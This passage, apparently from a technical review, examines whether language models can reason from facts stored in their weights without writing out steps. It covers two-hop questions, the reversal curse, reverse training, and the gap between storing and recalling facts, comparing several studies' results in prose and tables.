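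Comparing the results with the model's own earlier scores gives a similar result. With 400 questions in each test, a change at least as large as the rise from 50.8 to 56 per cent has a probability of about 0.14 if nothing really changed. For the rise from 50.5 to 59.5 per cent, the probability is about 0.01. Neither figure is corrected for the learning rates. All these calculations treat the questions as independent, which they aren't quite, because the same people can appear in several of them. They also leave out the variation between training runs, which could easily be a few points.

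Regardless of the statistics, most of the gap remains on every task, so the model still fails in the sense that matters for the argument. But the chain gain means that the conclusion-only examples had some effect, even without any instruction to recall the intermediate facts.

### What else changes when the model writes out the facts

The step-by-step result on the comparison task comes closest to a fix because it closes most of the gap, but the intervention changed more than recall.

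The step-by-step condition may not have changed the model's ability to recall a birth year when asked. The model recalled both birth years in 89.8 per cent of cases, or about 95 per cent for each year if the errors are independent. This ability was already good from the start, since the model had to get more than 90 per cent of the trained facts right before it saw any reasoning examples. In the step-by-step condition, the model also produced the years before answering, because it was instructed to do so in the question.

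Writing the years down puts them in the context, so the step-by-step condition turns an out-of-context problem into an in-context one. This would fix the comparison task equally well whether the network had failed to recall the years internally or had recalled them but could not compare them within a single forward pass.

Writing also gives the network more computation, since every extra token means another forward pass. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, separated this effect from the content of the writing. They tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose written reasoning can be switched on or off, mostly on questions that need only one fact. In one condition, they replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent with reasoning off to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another.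 A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode.

The content of the reasoning also mattered. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context. Even with reasoning switched off, the model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. Repeated filler never fully matched real reasoning when the researchers checked whether any of up to 100 attempts was right.

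Extra computation probably matters less for LLaMA2-13B-chat, the model Hu and colleagues used. Gekhman and colleagues note that early studies found no benefit from filler text, and that later models could learn to use it through training. LLaMA2-13B-chat is an older model, and its step-by-step examples taught it to write facts, not filler. Still, nobody has measured how much the extra computation contributed.

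A few more conditions would have separated these effects. The researchers could have asked the model trained on step-by-step examples to answer directly, which would show whether the training had improved anything inside the network. They could also have asked it to write filler as long as its reasoning before answering. Finally, they could have changed one of the years it had written, say from 2010 to 1994, before letting it continue. If its answer then switched from yes to no, the model was basing its answer on the text it had written.

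The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than either of the two that Hu and colleagues draw. On the comparison task, the model could produce the facts and could reason from them once they were written down, but it did not do both in a direct answer. The experiment does not identify which internal step failed. On the transfer and chain tasks, the model failed at recall, possibly because of the training format, and the experiment did not test its reasoning.

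It is still true that the reasoning skill a model shows with facts in its prompt is not sufficient for out-of-context reasoning. This follows from the basic test alone, in which the model did well when the facts were in its prompt and no better than guessing when they were only in its weights. It holds regardless of what the 10,000 examples taught or why written steps help.

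## Other experiments that trained on reasoning examples

Hu and colleagues tried reasoning examples on one 13-billion-parameter model, with a few hundred invented people and at most 300 updates. A longer run, more people or a better model might have changed the result. Three other groups have run relevant experiments, and two of them trained the same models to answer both directly and in written steps.

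### Months, majors and luck

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained their models from scratch, so they knew every sentence the models had read. In the main experiment, a 12-layer GPT-2 learned from invented biographies of 100,000 people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, because a model that reads only one version tends to do badly on questions. After practising on questions about some of the people, the model could state almost every birth date and 98 per cent of majors, even for people the practice questions had not covered.

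The model learned these invented facts in pretraining, so if it can't reason from them, the cause can't be that they were added by fine-tuning.

Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on questions about some of these people, such as whether Anya Briar Forger was born in an even-numbered month, or later in the year than Sabrina Eugeo Zuberg. For questions about majors, they gave each of 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 (Communications got 28, Music 99) and asked whether one person's major was luckier than another's, and by how much. Luckiness never appears in the biographies, so the model could learn the scores only from the worked examples.

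Every example in one training set gave only the conclusion. In the other set, about half of the examples were step-by-step. For the question about Anya's and Sabrina's birth months, the step-by-step answer is "October; September. No." A marker in the test prompt determined whether the model wrote the facts first or answered directly. All the test questions were about people from a held-out group of 50,000.

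Here are the percentages of right answers when the worked examples covered 50,000 people.

| Task | Guessing | No steps in training or test | Steps in training only | Steps in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd birth month | 50.0 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Later birth month | 54.2 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Luckier major | 50.5 | 53.9 | 55.0 | 99.6 |
| Difference in luckiness | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 98.4 |

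With written steps throughout, the model was nearly perfect on every task. When it answered directly, it did well on months, which have only twelve possible values, but was close to guessing on majors, which have a hundred. Training on the written steps raised the direct scores by at most 2.2 points.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that step-by-step examples do not improve direct answers. That conclusion fits this model, but it fits a Llama-style model of the same size less well. When half of the Llama-style model's examples included steps, its score on direct answers to the question of who was born in a later month rose from 64.3 to 73.8 per cent.

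The table has no column for steps at test only, because the researchers never asked a model trained without written steps to produce them. Their nearest evidence is a handful of conversations in which GPT-4 got simple questions about politicians' birth dates wrong when it had to answer yes or no immediately, but right when it stated the dates first. GPT-4 had presumably read a great deal of written reasoning in training, so these conversations don't cleanly test whether writing steps helps a model trained without them.

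### How many people the examples covered

A model that looked up the birth month and then applied a rule would need to see each of the twelve months about once to learn which are even. The real model needed far more examples. It answered 60.4 per cent of the even-or-odd questions correctly when its conclusion-only examples covered 2,500 people, 75.9 per cent when they covered 10,000, and 95.3 per cent when they covered 50,000.

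Every run lasted 50,000 training steps, so the improvement came from a greater variety of people, not from longer training. The slow improvement suggests that the model wasn't learning a rule about months. It may have been learning to extract "even" or "odd" directly from what it had stored about each person.

At first, adding more people hardly helped with majors. The direct score on the luckier-major question was 52.5 per cent with 10,000 people and 53.9 per cent with 50,000. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained a model 5.5 times larger on biographies of five million people, with worked examples about 2.5 million of them. They write that this model still barely beat random guessing at ranking majors, but in their own results it scored 69.7 per cent, against 50.5 per cent for guessing. The same model scored 1.2 per cent on the difference in luckiness, which does fit their description.

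Conclusion-only examples can work when there are few enough possible values and enough people. The birth-year experiment had 20 possible years and drew its 10,000 examples from only a few hundred people, so more variety might have raised its scores. But the majors experiment suggests that learning to answer directly can take far more training than such a simple question should need.

### Is recall what fails here?

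When the model wrote out its steps, its accuracy depended mostly on whether it wrote the right facts. Allen-Zhu and Li check this with the same formula that predicted Hu and colleagues' step-by-step scores. With 10,000 people, the model wrote the correct birth month 91.0 per cent of the time. If it guessed on the rest, it would get 95.5 per cent of the even-or-odd questions right, and the model actually scored 94.2 per cent.

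The formula fails badly in one case. With 10,000 people in the examples, the model wrote the right major for 82.5 per cent of individuals, so it should have had both majors right for about 68 per cent of pairs. Yet it gave the correct difference in luckiness for only 21.6 per cent. It often wrote both majors correctly and still got the difference wrong, because it hadn't yet learned to do arithmetic on an arbitrary scale. With 50,000 people in the examples, it got 98.4 per cent of the differences right. Worked examples plainly did teach reasoning here, where the model had a rule to learn. Hu and colleagues' model, by contrast, could already compare one year with another before it saw any examples.

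The results for direct answers are harder to explain by recall. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the experiments with models that had first practised stating individual facts, such as a person's major. This made little difference to the main model, which scored 53.6 per cent instead of 53.9 on the luckier-major question. The Llama-style model's results were again different. Recall practice raised its direct score on the later-month question from 64.3 to 82.9 per cent, and adding step-by-step examples after that gained almost nothing, so the earlier benefit from those examples may also have come from practising recall. On majors, the Llama-style model stayed near chance either way.

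Another result suggests that the model can recall a person's major without writing it down. When asked directly for the luckiness score, the main model was right for 91.7 per cent of new people, but when asked for the score modulo 5 (the remainder after dividing by five), it was right for only 31.6 per cent, where guessing gives 20. To answer "28" for a Communications student, the network must have found the major internally. It may have learned to output "28" where it would otherwise have output "Communications". Using the major as an input to another operation seems much harder than replacing one output with another.

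At least in small models like these, the written steps also helped because of their content, not because they gave the model more computing time. When the researchers put meaningless filler (repeated dots) before the answer, they saw no noticeable difference. Gekhman and colleagues did find gains from filler in a much larger model.

### From attributes back to names

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested what they call inverse search, in which the model must name a person from their attributes. The biographies always start with the name. The researchers trained the model on inverse questions and answers about half of the people, then asked the same kinds of questions about the other half.

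After training on example inverse questions, which give a person's attributes and ask for the name, the model's accuracy on people not in those examples was close to zero. It stayed there when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name, when the inverse questions were included in the original training instead of a later stage, and when the models and datasets were larger. Accuracy improved only when the biographies themselves put some attributes before the name.

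The inverse-search result is relevant to the transfer and chain tasks, where Hu and colleagues' model had to produce a person's name. Their yes-or-no training format is still a likely cause of the failure, but a better format might not be enough unless it gives the names in both orders.

Allen-Zhu and Li call the failure a fundamental limitation of models trained to write from left to right. They found a similar pattern in GPT-4, which, given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, could produce the next sentence 65.9 per cent of the time but the previous one only 0.8 per cent. Calderon and colleagues showed that newer models answer many reverse questions about Wikipedia facts, but the training text of these models probably contains many of those facts in both orders.

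Writing out intermediate steps can sometimes get round the problem. GPT-4 can find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the verse number, subtracting one and then recalling the verse with that number. Each recall runs in a direction the model was trained on. This method relies on verse numbers, and biographies have no equivalent.

### Invented couples and 13,500 direct answers

Balesni and colleagues' experiment on fictional couples tests stronger models on true two-hop questions. Its dataset has 693 triplets, such as Russ, his spouse Hay, and Hay's birthplace, a city called Showing. The models learned both facts in every triplet. For 450 triplets, the training data also included the two-hop question, once with a direct answer and once with the steps written out. The other 243 were for testing.

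Each item had 30 paraphrases, for a total of 13,500 conclusion-only examples and 13,500 step-by-step examples. At test time, the prompt also included 20 examples from the training data. With this many examples, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o very likely learned what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

The models generalized well to the new couples when they answered step by step. GPT-4o did worse at this than GPT-4o-mini, which Balesni and colleagues tentatively attribute to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. All four models performed at chance when they answered directly.

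Accuracy can miss partial learning, because a model might move some probability towards the right city without making it the top choice. So for Llama and Qwen the researchers also compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss on the same answers in shuffled order. If a model had learned anything about which city went with which couple, the correct answers should have had a lower loss. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training. This is a stricter negative result than the one from the birth-year experiment, which reported only accuracy.

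The researchers then removed parts of Llama's training data. Without the step-by-step examples, the model still learned the individual facts but did much worse when it had to write its steps. The same happened when they removed the conclusion-only examples as well. This is close to a condition that Allen-Zhu and Li didn't test, in which the model writes steps only at test time. It indicates that letting the model write steps isn't enough unless it has also learned what to write. Direct answers stayed at chance with every training mixture.

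### Helping the network from the inside

The models may have needed more than examples, so Balesni and colleagues first tried training in stages. They wanted the network to store each marriage in a lower layer than the spouse's birthplace, because answering directly requires that order. They trained only Llama's lower layers, up to the twelfth, on who was married to whom, then the next dozen layers on the birthplaces, and then all 32 layers on two-hop questions. To limit forgetting, they ran the whole sequence twice.

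The loss on direct answers fell slightly but stayed near chance. Balesni and colleagues had reason to expect this. If the model stored facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would already be in a workable order, so order alone could not explain a total failure.

Their other method added a second loss during training on two-hop questions to encourage the network to represent the spouse internally. They computed this loss from the tenth layer's state at the end of the phrase describing the spouse. One version of the loss was low when that state predicted the word "Hay", and the other was low when the state was similar to the vector the network uses to represent that word.

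This extra loss fell to zero on the 450 training couples but stayed close to chance on new couples. The network had learned to produce Hay's name internally whenever a question mentioned Russ's spouse, but it had learned this separately for each couple. It never learned to look up spouses in general, even though it could name any of these spouses when asked directly. The researchers also point out that the method was limited because it rewarded the network for finding the spouse but not for using the spouse to find the birthplace.

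They suspect that the trouble comes from how the network learns to represent the middle person. Learning "Russ's spouse is Hay" trains it to produce Hay as an output, while learning where Hay was born trains it to take Hay as an input. When the network writes out its reasoning, it produces "Hay" as text and then reads it back in. When it answers directly, it has only an internal representation of Hay, which may work for producing the word but not for starting another look-up. This is speculation, but it would also fit Allen-Zhu and Li's model, which could rename a major far more easily than calculate with it.

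### When direct answers did work

The same models could answer directly in easier conditions. Balesni and colleagues put the two facts about each couple into one training document, always with the marriage first, and kept everything else the same. Llama then answered some of the held-out questions correctly. Adding sentences about the couple's height and hobbies between the two facts lowered accuracy only slightly. Facts about three other couples lowered it more, and facts about ten reduced it to chance, though the loss remained better than chance.

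Hu and colleagues had also tried placing facts side by side and gained only a point or two. One difference is that their model was trained on no reasoning examples in that condition, whereas Llama was trained on thousands. Another is that the document about Russ mentions Showing after his name, so the next-token loss can teach the model to connect the two directly. If it did, the model needed only one look-up to answer correctly at test time, instead of two. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

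Llama could also answer directly, without any fine-tuning, when its prompt mixed the facts about the target couple with facts about ten others. This makes it less likely that the difficulty of picking out the relevant facts explains much of why the model does better with facts in its prompt than with facts in its weights, although ten couples are far fewer than 693.

The most surprising success came when only one of the facts was new. The researchers taught Llama invented facts about fictional people, for instance that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions that also required a fact from pretraining, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. Across 17 small datasets of about 20 people each, Llama recalled more than 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the old ones, and it directly answered roughly 20 per cent of the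 questions that combined them.

Twenty per cent is low, but the model could hardly have exceeded 65 per cent, and its loss was well below the loss for shuffled answers. It could not have used a shortcut, because no document outside the experiment mentions Nadia. This training also included no reasoning examples. When both facts were new, Llama failed completely despite training on 13,500 direct examples, yet it had some success without any such examples when one fact was old. A shortage of worked examples was therefore not the main thing limiting the direct answers.

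Balesni and colleagues found that neither the learning rate, the number of passes through the data nor the paraphrases explained the contrast.

### Training only the names

Shaki and colleagues report better results for direct answers, using a very different kind of training. They added meaningless new tokens to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and trained only those tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them in the network. Everything the model learned about a new token therefore had to fit into that token's embedding, and any ability to reason had to come from the original network.

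The training items were yes-or-no questions with answers but no written steps. For the "smaller than" relation, the model was trained on comparisons between neighbouring tokens in a chain of ten, then tested on tokens further apart. In the basic version, the correct answer was yes for every training question about order and every test question about distant pairs. Llama scored 97 to 99 per cent on those test questions, but a model that always said yes would score 100 per cent.

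A second version added conclusions that follow from other properties of the relation, such as that a later token is not smaller than an earlier one. With these conclusions added, Llama averaged 65 per cent over all the tests and Mistral averaged 60 per cent, compared with a baseline of 49 per cent.

The results behind this average vary a lot. The test closest to the chain task is equality, where the model learns that *a* equals *b* and *b* equals *c* and must judge whether *a* equals *c*. Llama scored 62 per cent on this without the additional conclusions and 57 per cent with them. Over chains of four links, it scored about 45 per cent either way. These scores are roughly similar to the 59.5 per cent that Hu and colleagues obtained after conclusion-only examples, so the two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. On "is a proper subset of", however, the additional conclusions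 raised the score for two links from 59 to 66 per cent.

Scores for order were higher, and they rose with distance. Llama answered 61 per cent of questions correctly for tokens two places apart and 90 per cent for tokens nine places apart. This suggests that training had spread the tokens along a scale, on which distant ones are easy to tell apart. If the model were chaining facts one after another, longer chains should have been harder. Averaged over ten runs, the embeddings formed an ordered curve much like the one Llama uses for ordinary numbers. Shaki and colleagues conclude that the core of the reasoning happens during training, because the embeddings already contain the order before the question is asked.

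But the additional examples also made the order test easier. According to the researchers' description, the data included reversed pairs at every distance. A model that had learned "the ninth token is not smaller than the second" could answer the test question correctly just by reversing that fact. So some of the success may come from reversing one stored fact rather than combining several.

The comparison with reasoning from the prompt is also odd. With the facts about order in its prompt, Llama scored only 37 to 39 per cent on distant pairs, worse than guessing. Models usually do better with facts in the prompt than with facts learned in training, but here the result was reversed, so the prompt score is weak evidence of what the model could do with well-presented facts.

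The researchers also report that their models learned symmetry, which they take as evidence that the reversal curse comes from the ambiguity of the word "is". But their questions included both items, so the models only had to confirm a reversed statement, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to produce the missing name.

In the published version, Shaki and colleagues report that the scores were mostly statistically significantly better than chance, but that answers to any single question were unreliable. Asking a question in several phrasings and pooling the replies can produce the right answer. This is evidence of out-of-context reasoning without written steps, but the answers are much less consistent than those of a person who knew the facts would be.

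### What carried over to new cases

When researchers trained models on step-by-step examples and let them write out their reasoning, the models usually improved even on questions about people the examples had never mentioned. The facts about each new person were already in the weights, and the model had practised recalling them one at a time. It only had to learn from the examples which facts to write down, in what order, and, if the rule was new, how to combine them. The exceptions were the transfer and chain tasks of the birth-year experiment, where the model couldn't produce the facts.

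When a model answers directly, it has no sequence of steps to copy from the step-by-step examples, and training on them did little for direct answers in most tests. Examples that gave only the conclusion helped when the question had few possible answers and the examples covered many thousands of people. Otherwise, direct answers improved mainly when the facts appeared together in one document or when the model already knew one of them from pretraining.

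| Study | What the researchers trained | How they tested it | Result on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Conclusion-only examples about months | Direct answer | 86 to 95 per cent with 50,000 people, much less with fewer |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Conclusion-only examples about luckier majors | Direct answer | 54 per cent with 50,000 people, 70 per cent in a larger model with 2.5 million |
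| Allen-Zhu and Li | Both kinds of example | Written steps | 98 to nearly 100 per cent with 50,000 people |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Both kinds of example | Direct answer | Within about two points of conclusion-only training in the main model |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Questions from attributes to names | Naming new people | Near zero |
| Balesni and colleagues | Two new facts in separate documents, both kinds of example | Written steps | Good |
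| Balesni and colleagues | Two new facts in separate documents, both kinds of example | Direct answer | Chance, in accuracy and in loss |
| Balesni and colleagues | Two new facts in one document, both kinds of example | Direct answer | Above chance |
| Balesni and colleagues | One new fact, no reasoning examples | Direct answer that also needs a long-known fact | About 20 per cent |
| Shaki and colleagues | Embeddings of new tokens, on facts and related conclusions without steps | Direct yes or no about new pairs of the same tokens | 60 to 65 per cent on average, against a baseline of 49 |

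## Recall as a skill of its own

When models could write out their steps, they usually answered questions about new people correctly, as long as they could produce the facts. This suggests that models fail because they don't recall a fact when they need it, even though it is in their weights. Hu and colleagues end their paper by splitting this explanation into two problems: the model can't recall relations such as "same year as", and it doesn't look up facts unprompted, even when it can recall them if asked.

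For relations, they point to methods that train on text in both directions. For unprompted recall, they propose step-by-step examples or "pause tokens", which have no content but give the network more computation before it answers. Of these, they tested only the step-by-step examples.

If recall is a skill, practising it on some facts should help with others, but whether it does depends heavily on the direction of recall.

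### Facts that work in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on short statements about invented celebrities. Thirty facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of...", and another 30 put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 phrasings that kept the original order. The researchers then asked the models about every fact in both directions.

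These are the percentages of right answers from the largest GPT-3 model.

| Order in training | Question in the same direction | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50 per cent is partly due to the scoring, since it is harder to match a whole description exactly than a name. The researchers also looked for partial learning on reverse questions about the name-first facts, but the model gave the right name no more probability than a random one. The same pattern appeared in smaller GPT-3 models and in a fully fine-tuned Llama model. Yet when "A is B" is in the prompt, a model like GPT-4 can easily infer that B is A.

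Reversing a fact is about the simplest inference there is. The experiment included another 30 facts in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed, but these conclusion-only examples didn't help.

Thirty facts may be too few, but a later experiment in the same paper used many more. Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on 1,100 instructions, each to give a particular answer to a particular question. For 1,000 of these, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, and the researchers tested the models on the other 100. The models answered correctly more than 80 per cent of the time when the instructions had mentioned the question first, but less than 7 per cent of the time when they had mentioned the answer first, a rate the researchers attributed to chance.

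The effect is milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a famous person's parent 79 per cent of the time. It could name the famous child from the parent's name only 33 per cent of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative because they don't know what was in GPT-4's training data.

### Why next-token training has a direction

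For the text "A is B", the next-token loss contains the term −log P(B | "A is"). The model also has to predict A, but only from the text before it. The loss has no term for the probability of A given B, so training on the sentence does not directly reinforce predicting A from B, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains.

In principle, the forward probabilities contain enough information to answer the reverse question. By Bayes' rule,

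P(A | B) = P(B | A) · P(A) / P(B)

so a model could find the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" by going through every name it knows and checking how strongly each one predicts that description. A single forward pass is unlikely to carry out such a search over thousands of names.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" may change the network's weights so that its representation of A carries information about B. Changing the representation of B as well would help the model answer later questions that start from B, but the update depends only on how well the model predicted B from A.

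Other training objectives give different results. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which was trained with a different objective. On a reversed task, GLM scored about 80 per cent and Llama scored zero. A fine-tuning method from the same paper raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied why such methods work. Some of the methods hide words at various places in a text and train the model to fill them in. The researchers found that a model can reverse a fact only if its training made it predict the entity that answers the reverse question. They found little evidence that success came from a single representation usable in both directions, and their measurements were consistent with the model storing each direction separately. If so, a model that answers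 both "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" may have learned two facts where a person would have learned one.

Some researchers doubt that left-to-right models are stuck with this limit. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data but kept the usual kind of model. Their additional data raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversed facts from near zero to 50 per cent. This is a good reason not to call the limit absolute, though the model still failed on half of the reversals.

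### Training on reversed text

A more direct remedy is to let the model read every fact in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. For example, "Cruise was born to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" also appears as "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to born was Cruise". The model still predicts from left to right, but in the reversed text it has to predict Cruise after reading his mother's name. Another version of the method cuts the text into random chunks and reverses their order.

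Their simplest experiment used made-up pairs of code names. The training data stated every pair forwards and half of the pairs backwards, and the test asked for the other half backwards. The backward statements were again conclusion-only examples of reversal, and a model trained on this data in the standard way scored zero. Reverse training that kept names intact raised the score to 100 per cent. Reversing the order of all words, including those inside names, gave 95.8 per cent for two-word names but only 2 per cent for five-word names.

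Reverse training also worked on natural sentences about invented celebrities. Without it, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model could not name anyone from a description that had followed the name in training. Reverse training raised its accuracy to 89.7 per cent when the reversal kept names intact, and to 99 per cent when it kept random chunks of text intact. When the model had to produce a description from a name, keeping names intact raised the score only from 4 to 6 per cent, while keeping random chunks intact raised it to 70 per cent.

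The benefits can be very specific. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models had failed to name people from the attributes in their biographies. With reverse training on the same biographies, a model produced 99 per cent of full names when given all six attributes, but none when given only the birth date. Golovneva and colleagues explain that the name comes near the end of a reversed biography, after all the attributes, so the model associates it with the whole set.

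The gains in pretraining were much smaller. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text named the famous child of a given parent 0.9 per cent of the time. A model trained with the same amount of computation, but partly on reversed text, did so 3.6 per cent of the time. Only 5 per cent of its reversed text kept names intact, because finding names in so much text takes a lot of computation. Its average score on nine standard benchmarks was slightly lower, at 47.6 per cent compared with 49.4.

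In these experiments, training on examples of reversal didn't help the model reverse other facts, whereas rewriting a fact itself usually let the model recall it in reverse. Under ordinary training, then, reverse recall depends on what the training text made the model predict about each fact, and doesn't behave like a skill that generalizes from examples.

### What this would block in the birth-year tasks

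In the comparison task, the question gives two names, and the model needs the year that goes with each. It learned each year as the answer to a question containing the name, so both look-ups go in the trained direction and the reversal curse doesn't apply.

In Hu and colleagues' template for the transfer task, the relation starts with the person whose birth year the model has learned, as in "BlissfulHarbor was born in the same year as XenoGlimmer." The test question is about XenoGlimmer's birth year. To answer it, the model must get from XenoGlimmer to BlissfulHarbor and then recall BlissfulHarbor's birth year. If the model had learned the relation as an ordinary sentence with BlissfulHarbor first, the reversal curse would prevent the first step.

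In the chain task, the person who links the other two is named first in both facts. BlissfulHarbor shares a birth year with XenoGlimmer and with MeadowGlitter, and the question is about XenoGlimmer and MeadowGlitter. Starting from either of them, the model has to recall a fact backwards, from the second name to the first, to reach BlissfulHarbor. It fails at this step, so it never reaches the next one, which goes forwards.

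This matches the results with written steps, where the comparison task worked and the other two did not. But order alone can't explain why recall of the relations was exactly zero, because Hu and colleagues shuffled the names. Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding supports the other explanation, that the yes-or-no format never made the model predict either name from the other.

Reverse training could help here for a slightly different reason. Reversing "MeadowGlitter and XenoGlimmer were born in the same year" puts the words about the shared year first, then XenoGlimmer, then MeadowGlitter. If the loss covers the whole text, the model practices predicting MeadowGlitter from the relation and the other name, which it doesn't do with the original order.

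The direction of recall can't explain why direct answers fail, however. On the comparison task, direct answers stayed close to guessing although every look-up went in the trained direction. With Balesni and colleagues' couples, going from Russ to his spouse Hay and then to Hay's birthplace also follows the order of the training facts, yet the models answered at chance. To account for these cases, we need the other half of Hu and colleagues' explanation, that the model doesn't start the recall.

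### Stored facts that models can't recall

The clearest evidence that models store facts they fail to recall comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which also provided the comparison of direct and reverse questions about Wikipedia facts. Calderon and colleagues tested whether a wrong answer means the fact is missing or the model can't get to it. Their storage test gives the model the source text leading up to the fact, and their recall test leaves that text out.

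Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when they had to answer directly. When they wrote out their reasoning before answering ("thinking"), they still failed to recall 11 to 12 per cent.

The researchers conclude that recall is now the main obstacle to factual accuracy. As models get larger, the problem seems to shift from storage to recall. The share of facts that the model had not stored and could not answer fell from 85 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 23 per cent in the largest (27 billion), while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

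The definitions somewhat exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a model has to pass only one of the two storage tests but all four recall questions. If a model passed each test 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would count as having stored 99.75 per cent of the facts but knowing only 81 per cent, even though storage and recall were equally reliable. Real results on the same fact are not independent, so the true distortion is probably smaller. A gap also remains under a looser definition, because GPT-5 failed to recall 17 per cent of stored facts on direct questions alone.

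Comparisons within the recall test avoid this problem and show that recall depends on how common the fact is. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent from the least visited fifth. When it had to answer directly, it recalled 84.6 per cent of the stored facts from popular pages but only 63.3 per cent from obscure ones, a gap about four times as large as the gap in storage.

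Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It reduced Gemini 3 Pro's gap between popular and rare facts from about 21 points to 12.5, and GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. Models trained to think recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20 per cent of the facts they hadn't stored. If thinking mainly worked answers out from other knowledge, it should have mattered less whether the particular fact was stored.

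### More attempts, more time and related facts

*Thinking to Recall*, the study that replaced a model's reasoning with repeated filler, also tested whether reasoning lets a model reach answers it could not otherwise find. A model with reasoning might simply favour answers it was already fairly likely to give. To find out, Gekhman and colleagues measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, then

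pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the advantage often grew with more attempts. For Qwen3-32B on one of the sets, SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k in some cases. If reasoning only made rare answers more frequent, the gap should have closed as *k* grew, because repeated attempts turn up rare answers even without reasoning. For example, an answer that comes up once in a hundred attempts gives a pass@1 of 1 per cent but a pass@100 of about 63 per cent.

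With 100 attempts, a model may also hit the right answer by guessing many different ones, especially when the answer is a year. Lucky guesses are less likely on the second set, EntityQuestions, because the researchers chose types of question with many possible answers. If an answer doesn't appear in 100 attempts, they can conclude that the model was very unlikely to produce it, but not that it never could.

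The controls show that reasoning helps partly by giving the network more computation. On SimpleQA-Verified, longer filler improved the results up to 2,048 tokens, but filler of 4,096 tokens or more made them worse. Giving a model a longer pause, as Hu and colleagues propose, would therefore not be enough on its own.

Related facts contributed more. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave a wrong name with reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. When the researchers gave it that list without the statement identifying the tenth king, it answered correctly even with reasoning off. With filler of similar length instead, it named the wrong king. Across EntityQuestions, a short list of facts worked as well as the full reasoning it replaced.

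This kind of priming differs from the steps in a two-hop answer. The first nine kings don't imply who the tenth was, but listing them seems to make his name easier to recall, much as reciting a poem from the beginning helps a person remember a later line. In a two-hop question, the intermediate fact is a premise because it determines whose birth year the model must recall.

### When the intermediate facts are wrong

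Recalling more facts also creates more chances for error. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 pieces of reasoning per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4 per cent of the time when all the checked facts were true and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with false facts still did worse, but by much less than the overall figures suggest. The fitted lines relating the two success rates had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect. This comparison does not prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, since something else in an attempt could cause both. Inserting a false fact into otherwise good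 reasoning would be a cleaner test.

In a simulation that used fact checks to choose existing attempts without false facts, expected accuracy rose from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 per cent on EntityQuestions. These results show a possible gain, but the simulation is not a finished method.

A false intermediate fact should do more damage in a two-hop question, because the model starts the next look-up from it. Step-by-step examples teach a model to write an intermediate fact every time, even when it can't recall the right one, as with the relations in the birth-year experiment.

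### Training a model to recall better

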